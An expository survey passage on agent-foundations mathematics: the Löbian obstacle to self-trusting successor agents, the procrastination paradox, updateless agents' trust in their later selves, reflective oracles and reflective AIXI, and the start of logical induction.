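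Suppose the predecessor considers building a successor with the same goal, theory and rule, but which checks proofs twice as fast. This looks like an obvious improvement. Let $S(b)$ mean "action $b$ is safe" and $\Box$ mean "$T$ proves that". The predecessor reasons as follows.

1. It reads the successor's code and proves that, for every action $b$, the successor takes $b$ only if $\Box S(b)$.
2. To approve the successor, it has to prove that the successor takes $b$ only if $S(b)$.
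3. It can get from the first statement to the second if it can prove $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$ for every $b$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$ only if it already proves $S(b)$.

The predecessor can therefore approve the successor only by proving that each action the successor might take is safe, which it cannot do if those actions are unpredictable. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. It is strange because the predecessor itself acts on proofs in $T$. It accepts that an action is safe once it has the proof, but it cannot accept in advance that every such proof will be right.

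The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that the new version would do better. Such a machine cannot justify switching to a faster proof searcher with the obvious argument that faster search would find more genuine improvements. It may still make the switch if it has another justification.

Replacing "safe" with a looser standard does not solve the problem. Suppose an action counts as acceptable if it is safe or if $T$ proves that it is acceptable. The missing step, that anything provably acceptable is acceptable, is then true by definition. But Löb's theorem then implies that $T$ proves every action acceptable, including harmful ones.

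### What it costs to avoid the obstacle

The predecessor could give its successor a weaker theory. Consider a sequence of theories that starts with PA, where each later theory adds the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent using the fifth theory can approve a successor using the fourth, because its axioms include the assumption that the fourth theory's theorems are true. That successor can approve one using the third, and so on down to PA, where the approvals stop. Researchers have compared this weakening to the shortening of telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, each time a cell divides. The sequence can be extended beyond all the finite levels, but starting at one of these higher levels doesn't help, because any descent from it still ends after finitely many steps.

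The agent also loses some mathematical ability with each step down. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by fixed rules, and the player eventually wins with any strategy. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but only a stronger theory can prove it for all heights at once.

Another approach uses an infinite sequence of theories $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$, all at least as strong as PA, each with the axiom that whatever the next one proves is true. The simplest version is inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns any proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$, so $T_0$ can prove that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every statement.

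Adding a condition to the axiom can prevent this. $T_n$ assumes that whatever $T_{n+1}$ proves is true, provided that $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent can check any particular $n$ by calculation, so it can always trust its immediate successor. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every $n$, and without that, raising the indices no longer works. The drawback is that $T_0$ can prove that it would contradict itself if the condition held for every $n$. It therefore proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is almost certainly false.

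A construction called parametric polymorphism keeps a single theory and adds a symbol $k$ for an unspecified whole number. Its new axiom is

$$k > 0 \;\to\; \big(\Box P(k) \to P(k-1)\big),$$

where $\Box$ now means provability in the enlarged theory. Let $P(k)$ say that an action is safe for $k$ steps. If the successor proves this, the predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for $k-1$ steps, as long as $k$ is above zero.

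The axiom is harmless however large $k$ is. If $k$ is 0, the axiom is trivially true. If the theory is true when $k$ is $n$, then everything it proves is true when $k$ is $n$, which makes the axiom true when $k$ is $n+1$. An outside observer can therefore choose $k$ as large as they like and conclude that the agents are safe for any number of steps. The agents cannot draw this conclusion, because they don't know what $k$ is, or even that it is above zero. It is also unclear what it would mean for a real agent to believe in such a number.

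Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged that technical methods of this kind only partly solve the underlying puzzle. They also left open how an agent should judge its successors when it reasons with probabilities or has limited computing power.

### The procrastination paradox

The endless series of theories creates another problem when agents can put things off. One example is an infinite line of agents, each of which builds the next. Their shared goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. Each agent presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will, and each uses a theory that assumes its successor's proofs are right.

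The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have proved that a later agent will. It assumes that such a proof is correct. In both cases somebody presses the button later, so the first agent doesn't press it. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

No agent has made a mistake in logic. Each has proved that some later agent will press the button, but no proof identifies which one, and in fact none of them does. A theory can prove such a claim without contradicting itself, because it can deny that each particular agent presses the button without denying that some agent does. The theories may therefore be consistent, but some of what they prove about ordinary whole numbers is false, so they are not sound. This holds for every infinite chain of theories in which each asserts the truth of everything the next one proves. The series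 that uses ZF, with its unidentified number that encodes a contradiction, is an example.

Using probabilities doesn't automatically avoid this failure. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives it for agents that consult a reflective oracle. Let $b_n$ be the oracle's probability that agent $n$ or some later agent presses the button. Agent $n$ must press if $b_{n+1}$ is below 1, and otherwise may press or not. If $b_n$ were below 1, $b_{n+1}$ would be too, since any press counted in $b_{n+1}$ is also counted in $b_n$. Agent $n$ would then have to press, making $b_n$ equal to 1, which is a contradiction. So every $b_n$ must be 1, no agent is required to press, and the oracle can assign probability 1 to a press that never happens.

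A commenter on that post attributes the problem to an endless chain of responsibility. If the agents live in a finite world, or start on some rung of the ladder and go down, the chain ends and one of them presses the button. Another participant found it hard to care about decisions involving infinitely many agents. The usual answer is that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal theory that misses this fails to capture how people reason.

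Benja Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents to goals for which very late events hardly matter. If the value of a press falls by a tenth with each step of delay, pressing now is worth 1 and pressing later is worth at most 0.9, so the first agent presses. But for some goals, very late events still matter. One participant asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts for ever.

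The paradox poses no direct danger to a finite machine, but it rules out the simplest hope for tiling, an endless line of agents in which each fully trusts the next and all of them are right.

### Whether working systems need proofs

Engineers mostly test AI systems instead of proving theorems about them. In the post that announced the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky granted that its contents were very far from how a realistic AI would work. He argued for proof because small risks accumulate over repeated rewrites. If every rewrite carried an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, an agent that rewrote itself 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Statistical tests leave some such risk at each step, but a proof from true axioms does not. He also thought proof was better suited to self-modification than to other problems, because self-modification would at first happen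 inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

One reader objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible ways to model a self-improving AI, for example as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. The reader argued that work on any one model was therefore unlikely to matter, and that it might be better to wait until people knew what advanced AI would look like. Yudkowsky compared the research to describing a program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. He said that this is a long way from building a real chess program, but that someone who cannot do it has not understood the game. He added that nobody could be certain the comparison held.

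The comparison is a reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that a practical system would fail without a solution. Another comment in the same discussion gives a better reason to think the subject matters. An agent that gathers information because it expects to make better decisions with it already relies on the judgement of its future self. This kind of trust is therefore an issue for any sophisticated learner, even one that never edits its code, though the trust doesn't have to rest on proof.

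Proof has also attracted interest for more practical reasons. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that advances in software verification and large language models justify revisiting programs that modify themselves. If every modification must come with a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even though it changes while it runs.

### From proof to probability

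Reasoning with probabilities adds a difficulty, because new information can turn a good action into a bad one, whereas in logic a new fact never invalidates an old proof. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least 20 dollars on average, and someone offers it a bet that pays 50 dollars if a fair coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. The bet is worth 30 dollars on average, so the agent accepts. But if the agent first learns that the coin landed tails, the bet is worth only 10 dollars, and the agent should refuse.

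This matters for designs in which an untrusted component suggests proofs and a trusted component checks them. If the agent acts only on proofs, a suggester that withholds information can at worst prevent it from doing something good. But if the agent acts on probabilities, a suggester that knows the coin landed tails can make it accept the bet by withholding that fact.

It is also unclear what standard the agent should hold a successor to. A limited agent cannot find the best possible successor, but if it accepts any that is good enough, it can end up accepting an absurd one. Suppose the target is an average utility of 20 and the successor knows how to produce 100. The successor could choose at random, producing 100 with probability 0.3, doing nothing with probability 0.6 and destroying 100 with probability 0.1. Its average would be 30 − 10 = 20, so the agent would accept it.

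In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that agents that reason with probabilities might be able to trust their successors without the elaborate constructions that proof requires, but Armstrong did not prove it.

Self-reference still limits what such an agent can know about itself. The sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below one half" is true if the agent gives it such a probability and false otherwise, like the machine that does the opposite of a forecast of its own button press. An agent therefore cannot both know all its own probabilities exactly and draw the obvious conclusions from them.

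### When updateless agents leave themselves alone

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues set out to prove, for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), the kind of positive result that Armstrong's remark had left open. They define trust between an agent at one moment, the trustor, and an agent at another, the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it would not prefer to modify the trustee when given the chance. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are possible. The trustor and trustee can be different agents. The trustor could be a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system, or an AI system that is content to let people alter it or shut it down.

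In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond to other observations in a particular way. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For a robot that alters its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to use the iron. A policy can be rewritten without self-modification by replacing each such action with its counterpart and writing the forced responses directly into the policy. This rewritten version, called the effective policy, produces the same outward behaviour.

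Demski and colleagues then assume *Policy Fairness*, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. No tiling theorem seems possible without some assumption of this kind, because the environment could otherwise punish agents that leave themselves unmodified.

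Demski and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. Given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. The proof takes one step and depends entirely on Policy Fairness. Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy with the same expected utility and no self-modification. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying. Because the agent makes a single choice that covers everything, it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

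UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it has to trust its later decisions, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press either a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

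The best plan is to press green twice. But suppose the agent thinks that its other self presses red with probability $r$, whatever it does now. Pressing green is then worth $10(1-r)$ dollars and pressing red is worth $5r$ dollars, so the agent presses red if $r$ is above two thirds. If it reasons this way on both occasions, it gets 5 dollars instead of 10. Such an agent would gain by modifying itself to be more like UDT 1.1.

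Theorem 2 rules out such cases with another assumption, *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent also judges each action in it to be at least as good as its actual action in the same situation. The button example violates this because always pressing green is the better policy, but the agent judges each press of green to be worse.

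Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that it judges the effective policy's action in that situation to be at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy's action involves no self-modification, so the agent cannot strictly prefer the self-modifying action.

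This result relies on coordination, and Demski and colleagues admit that it does so too heavily. The agent trusts itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, so the theorem doesn't explain how such trust could arise. Theorem 3 is an attempt to derive the trust from the agent's knowledge of how it decides, with five new assumptions in place of the earlier ones.

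- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its counterpart would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: if the agent's later response is its part of the best pair of present and later actions, the agent expects at least the value of that pair, even without knowing which response it will be.
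- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the response that looks best to its later self, considered alone, is also its part of the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions this leads to.

The proof compares a self-modification with what the agent could achieve without one. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that the modification is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one now and one later, in which the present action involves no self-modification. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent expects at least that much if its later self takes the later action in that pair. Action Coordination implies that a later self following UDT 1.0 will take that action, and Knowledge of Decision Procedure implies that the later self does follow UDT 1.0. So some present action without self-modification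 is worth at least as much as the modification.

This agent trusts a later self whose actions it cannot predict, as the Vingean condition requires. But the proof depends heavily on Faith in Joint Argmax, which Demski and colleagues acknowledge is a very strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and say it almost violates the Vingean condition. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and others had proposed a way to do this without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out.

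The limits on self-modification are also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can relax them considerably but not remove them, at least for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it cannot learn whether the change was good.

They call all these results sketches, and think a realistic theorem would have to cover agents that are still working out what their beliefs imply. UDT fits such agents badly, because an earlier self that has barely begun to think may make almost arbitrary judgements.

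Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show how they would like an agent to behave. In the original problem, Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for 10 dollars on tails. On heads, it gives the agent 100 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. In the variant, the coin's bias is unknown and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay only if it estimates the chance of tails to be below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to. They start from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements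 that the agent has not yet proved or refuted. But it is not obvious what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking, and they offer only conjectures about the conditions that would make a tiling theorem possible.

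## Reflective oracles: modelling agents as powerful as oneself, 2015 to 2025

An agent that has to trust a future self or play against a twin must reason about something as powerful as itself. AIXI cannot do this, because it considers only environments that some program computes, and no program computes AIXI. Reflective oracles, introduced in 2015, make such reasoning possible for agents with unlimited computing power.

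### Why ordinary oracles are not enough

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from matching pennies, a game in which player 1 wins if the two coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited time and memory, and each has the other's source code. Player 1 could try to predict player 2 by running player 2's program, but if player 2 does the same, the two simulations never finish.

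In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether a given program will ever stop. A player with a halting oracle could predict any opponent that is an ordinary program but not, in general, an opponent that uses the same oracle. Predicting that opponent would take a stronger oracle, and the same problem would arise if the opponent had the stronger oracle too.

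Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that the same thing happens in learning. Machines with a given deterministic oracle cannot compute the forecasts of the version of Solomonoff's ideal predictor built for them. A stronger oracle makes those forecasts computable, but it also adds hypotheses, and machines with the stronger oracle cannot compute the forecasts of the ideal predictor for the larger set.

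### How a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering some of them at random. The machines are programs that can toss coins and call the oracle. A query names a machine $M$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $M$ is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, the oracle must follow two rules:

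$$\Pr(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it always answers yes}, \qquad \Pr(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it always answers no}.$$

If the two probabilities are equal, the oracle may answer yes with any probability. Each call is independent, so a machine that repeats a query may get a different answer.

A machine can query the oracle on whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $x$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $1-x$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make $1-x$ equal to 0. If $1-x$ were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make $1-x$ equal to 1. So $x$ must be exactly one half. The oracle then answers at random and the machine outputs 1 half the time, which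 is consistent with both rules.

The same reasoning gives the results for other machines that ask about themselves.

| What the machine does | $p$ | Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the machine outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite of the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the opposite of the answer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Asks twice, outputs 1 only if both answers are no | 0.5 | about 0.29 | 0.5 |
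| Copies the answer | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

The copying machine has three consistent outcomes, and the definition allows any of them. So there are many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about machines like this one.

Some machines may run forever. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never halts, the oracle divides the remaining probability of 0.2 between the two outputs. It may therefore treat the machine's probability of outputting 1 as any single number from 0.5 to 0.7.

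### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that a reflective oracle exists. The argument uses two infinite tables. The query table lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query, and the machine table lists the probability that each machine outputs 1. Both tables start with arbitrary numbers, which the argument then corrects as follows.

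- For a query about $M$ and $p$, the corrected entry is 1 if the machine table puts $M$ above $p$, and 0 if it puts $M$ below $p$. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- For a machine, look one step ahead. If it halts, its corrected entry is its output. If it tosses a coin, the entry is the average for the two states it might enter. If it calls the oracle, the entry is a similar average, weighted by the probabilities in the query table.

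A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own allowed corrections. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the allowed corrections to form a set without gaps, so the oracle must be able to answer at random. For the machine that does the opposite of the oracle's answer, the corrected answer jumps from 0 to 1 as the machine's probability passes one half. At exactly one half, any number from 0 to 1 must be allowed, because otherwise the jump would skip the only consistent answer.

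### Players as ordinary parts of the world

Classical game theory starts from a list of players, which it treats as different in kind from everything else in the world. Fallenstein and colleagues instead describe the world as a single machine that may have agents anywhere inside it. An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities between 0 and 1 considers a machine $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

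$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$. This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with probability above one half, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. It never runs $E$, so it always halts, even if $E$ refers to other agents that refer back to it.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let players 1 and 2 show heads with probabilities $r$ and $q$. The formula gives $q$ for player 1's machine and $1-r$ for player 2's. If $q$ were above one half, player 1 would always show heads, so $1-r$ would be 0 and player 2 would never show heads, contradicting the assumption. Assuming $q$ is below one half also leads to a contradiction, so $q$ is one half, and similar reasoning shows that $r$ is too. Both players are then indifferent between heads and tails,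 and they randomise without needing a motive because they follow the oracle's random answer.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game results from some reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must choose a side, with a payoff of 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. Depending on the oracle, they both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random and crash half the time.

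These agents follow causal decision theory. Fallenstein and colleagues give each one a version of the world machine that takes the agent's action as an input, so the agent doesn't have to work out for itself what would happen if it acted differently. This avoids the five-and-ten problem without solving it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both agents defect because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

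### Reflective AIXI

Also in 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used the oracle to design a version of AIXI whose environment can include other agents of the same kind. Their paper stated without proof the key claim that a machine with the oracle can carry out the best policy for any environment in the agent's class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved it in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

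The class contains every environment that a machine with the reflective oracle can produce, with the oracle distributing any missing probability. As in the Solomonoff prior, environments with shorter descriptions get more weight. A machine can find the probability of any event in such an environment by repeated halving. It queries the oracle on whether the probability is above 1/2 and then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth. A machine with the oracle can therefore update the weights and produce the agent's overall forecast, so the forecast is also a member of the class.

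The agent must then choose the best action. It can estimate the values of two actions as precisely as it likes, but no estimate can show that they are exactly equal. If they are, an agent that waits until one action proves better will wait forever. Leike and colleagues use the same method as the players in matching pennies. They define a machine that outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when the first action is better, and ask the oracle about it. If the actions tie, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal.

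A machine with the oracle can therefore compute the agent's policy. The same is true of any computable world in which several such agents interact, so each agent's prior gives that world a positive probability. This solves the grain of truth problem for agents that reason about opponents as powerful as themselves.

With the new class, the agent can no longer represent its own death as the absence of further percepts, as AIXI can, because the oracle redistributes all missing probability. The agent still acts and observes through fixed channels. It can model a copy of itself elsewhere in the world, but the definition does not cover a world that rewrites the agent.

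### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding an oracle, but Leike and colleagues found a method that works in the limit. Their program lists all possible queries. At level $k$, it considers tables that answer the first $k$ queries with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs each machine named in those queries for $k$ steps and rejects a table if the results already contradict it. If a table passes, the program tries to extend it to level $k+1$, and if no extension passes, it backtracks.

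Each level has only finitely many tables, so the program can return to it only finitely often. Its answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle, which makes that oracle limit-computable. However, nobody can tell how close the answers are at any given moment.

Reflective AIXI's policy is then also limit-computable, unlike exact AIXI's, so one can stop the program at any time and get a provisional policy. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. It is still far from practical, since the first ten queries alone allow about 10³⁰ tables.

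The result also implies that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a machine could use it to compute, in finite time, the answer that the search eventually settles on for a query about that machine. The machine could then do the opposite with certainty, which no reflective oracle allows.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on repeated games requires the players' beliefs to contain a grain of truth. In 2016, Leike and colleagues claimed that agents with a reflective oracle meet this condition. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper, later acknowledged that it had not proved the claim or constructed the class of strategies the claim needs.

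They supplied both. Each player models every opponent as a weighted mixture of all strategies computable with the oracle, and plays a best reply. This reply is also computable with the oracle, so every opponent's mixture includes it. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play in any computable repeated game therefore approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually show heads about half the time, although nothing in their reasoning requires them to randomise.

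Nachbar's impossibility theorem does not apply, because it requires every randomising strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart in the same class. Wyeth and colleagues describe a randomising strategy in the class that has no such counterpart. In round $t$, it queries the oracle about what the $t$-th machine on a list of all machines would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one differs from this strategy in at least one round.

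Foster and Young's theorem, in which small random changes to the payoffs prevent learning, does not apply either. Those changes are drawn from a continuous range, and a machine with the oracle can compute only a vanishingly small part of it. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs, through its treatment of machines that never halt, until two actions have exactly equal value. This answers the theorem, but it relies on the oracle for fine-tuning that no player has any reason to do.

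### Games that the players do not know

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs. If players don't know the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which player 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Each could win every round by changing strategy, but each has a prior under which any change would probably bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments or learns that this belief is wrong.

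Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true before drawing again. After seeing the green light, the agent at the lamp machine gives type A a probability of 0.75, so it would draw type A and press left three times in four, and otherwise draw type B and press right. It follows each draw for long enough to cover most of the weight it gives to future rewards. If a reward's weight shrinks by a tenth with each step of delay, the next 22 steps account for 90 per cent of the total.

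Leike and colleagues state that if every player uses Thompson sampling over the oracle's class of environments, they converge to an approximate equilibrium. For any positive margin, the probability that a player's strategy is within that margin of a best reply tends to 1. The result covers every computable game in extensive form, where players move in sequence and may see different things. The rounds need not repeat, and the players need not know at the start that anyone else exists. The strategies are limit-computable.

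Wyeth and colleagues give fuller proofs and extend the oracle to any finite number of actions and percepts. They also find that the prior's weights must sum to exactly 1. The usual Solomonoff weights sum to less, so an agent that tried to draw a hypothesis using them might never get one.

Players are guaranteed only to learn to respond well in the situations they actually meet. They may still have badly mistaken beliefs about what would happen elsewhere. The standard also compares a player with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that explores its way into a trap counts as playing optimally once it has no way out.

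### Rules that cover only part of the data

An embedded agent cannot store a full description of its world, but it may still discover rules that hold for parts of that world. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. In their example, the odd bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts, and its forecasts for the even bits repeatedly become uncertain again.

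Kusum, in a fellowship project, proves that a version with a reflective oracle does learn the rule. Kusum compares the predictor with a second forecaster that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. A machine with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the second forecaster is one of the predictor's hypotheses. If its prior weight is $2^{-100}$, the predictor's total loss can exceed its loss by at most 100 bits. The two differ only on the even bits, where the second forecaster is always right. The predictor can therefore give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, and the probability it gives the correct even bit tends to 1. This argument fails for the original predictor because none of its hypotheses can copy its forecasts.

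Kusum also shows that the predictor's probabilities match observed frequencies on every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses. If the predictor gives probabilities close to 0.7 infinitely often, about 70 per cent of those predictions come true in the long run.

### One oracle for everyone

All the results about several agents assume that they consult the same oracle. Suppose one of the two drivers uses an oracle with which both keep left, and the other uses an oracle with which both keep right. Each is certain that the other will keep to the same side as they do, and they crash. A shared oracle prevents this by making the agents expect the same one of several consistent outcomes. The convergence theorems therefore explain how players learn each other's strategies, but not why their beliefs are compatible to begin with.

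Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify in general. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is also more natural for an agent that predicts its own actions, since that agent can use one oracle for both itself and its world. Two separate agents could construct the same oracle by running Leike and colleagues' search in the same order, but they would first need to agree on the order.

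The choice of oracle also affects which strategies the agents can consider. They can consider every computable strategy whichever oracle they use, but no single oracle lets them consider every possible strategy. Wyeth and colleagues show that any pattern of behaviour is computable with some reflective oracle, because an oracle may assign any behaviour to a machine that never halts.

### Unlimited computation

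Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited computing power, but argue that a perfect reasoner inside its own world can still help to separate the difficulties of being embedded from those of limited computation. Their oracle deals with the difficulty of predicting an equal, but it does so by removing all uncertainty about what programs that halt will output. To find out whether the trillionth decimal digit of π is odd, an agent with the oracle needs only one query, about a program that calculates the digit and outputs 1 if it is odd. The theory therefore gives no guidance to an agent that knows such a program but has no time to run it.

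Wyeth and Hutter consider this the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and a serious one. They are also unsure how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself, since an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a faster processor.

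## Logical induction: beliefs under limited computation, 2016

Someone who knows a program for the digits of π but has no time to run it may still have to bet on the trillionth digit. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard for beliefs formed under such limits and described a program that meets it without an oracle.

### Not knowing what one's beliefs imply

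Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that an agent could remove by thinking for longer. Suppose a woman knows which program a computer is running but not what it will output. The program may check whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and she has not done the calculation. Her uncertainty about the digit is logical. The input may instead depend on a coin toss she has not seen, and thinking cannot tell her how the coin landed. An embedded agent has much logical uncertainty because its world contains computations too large for it to carry out.

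Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. If the digit is even, its evenness follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The woman would then have to be as sure that the digit is even as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950, and the philosophers Ian Hacking (1967) and Daniel Garber (1983) were among the first to try relaxing logical omniscience. On Hacking's approach, the rule about implications applies to a person only once she has proved the implication, but this leaves open what she should believe before then. Garber's interest came from the history of science, where physicists counted an oddity in Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity, although they had known about the oddity for decades. An ideal Bayesian would have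 taken it into account from the start. The physicists had newly learned that the theory implied the oddity, which is a logical fact.

A computer cannot satisfy the ordinary rules either. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that probabilities consistent with a rich theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA) must give probability 1 to every theorem, including every true statement about what a halting program outputs. No program can calculate such probabilities, because a machine could run that program to find out what the machine itself will output, and then output the opposite.

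### Why updating on theorems may never settle

If an agent starts from a computable prior that ignores most logical relations and applies Bayes' rule whenever it learns a new theorem, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to a conjecture $\varphi$ and to each of an infinite list of other statements $\psi_1, \psi_2, \ldots$, and treats them all as independent. Every $\psi$ is a theorem, but the agent has not seen the proofs. It then learns the theorem "if $\varphi$, then $\psi_1$". This excludes the case in which $\varphi$ is true and $\psi_1$ is false, so the probability of $\varphi$ falls to 1/3. Learning "if not $\varphi$, then $\psi_2$" returns it to 1/2, and learning "if not $\varphi$, then $\psi_3$" raises it to 2/3. Depending on the order in which the agent learns such theorems, the probability can move between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, even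 though every theorem is true and the agent applies Bayes' rule correctly.

If $T_n$ stands for the first $n$ theorems taken together, the agent's probability for $\varphi$ is

$$P(\varphi \mid T_n) = \frac{P(\varphi \text{ and } T_n)}{P(T_n)}.$$

Neither the numerator nor the denominator of this fraction can increase as $n$ grows. If the denominator approaches a positive number, the fraction converges. But in the example, each new theorem reduces the denominator, $P(T_n)$, by at least a sixth. The denominator therefore shrinks to zero, and the fraction can keep oscillating. The agent's prior has no grain of truth about logic, because it gives zero probability to all the theorems being true together.

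Using the Solomonoff prior doesn't help. Garrabrant and colleagues consider conditioning it on more of the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) each day. The joint prior probability of the axioms added so far must tend to zero. Otherwise, a randomised program would have a positive chance of writing out a complete and consistent extension of PA, which is impossible.

### Sentences as shares

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) had described a program whose probabilities converge along a series of equivalent sentences, to 1 if the sentences are provable and to 0 if they are disprovable. It left open whether any such program also settles on consistent probabilities for sentences that are neither provable nor disprovable. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this problem by treating probabilities as prices in a market.

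"Logical Induction" describes a market in which each sentence has a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Every day the agent publishes new prices, and a separate "deductive process" adds to a list of proved theorems. On day $n$, the list might contain everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most $n$ characters.

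A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. An efficiently computable trader computes its order for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The order may depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot make a trader jump from buying to selling.

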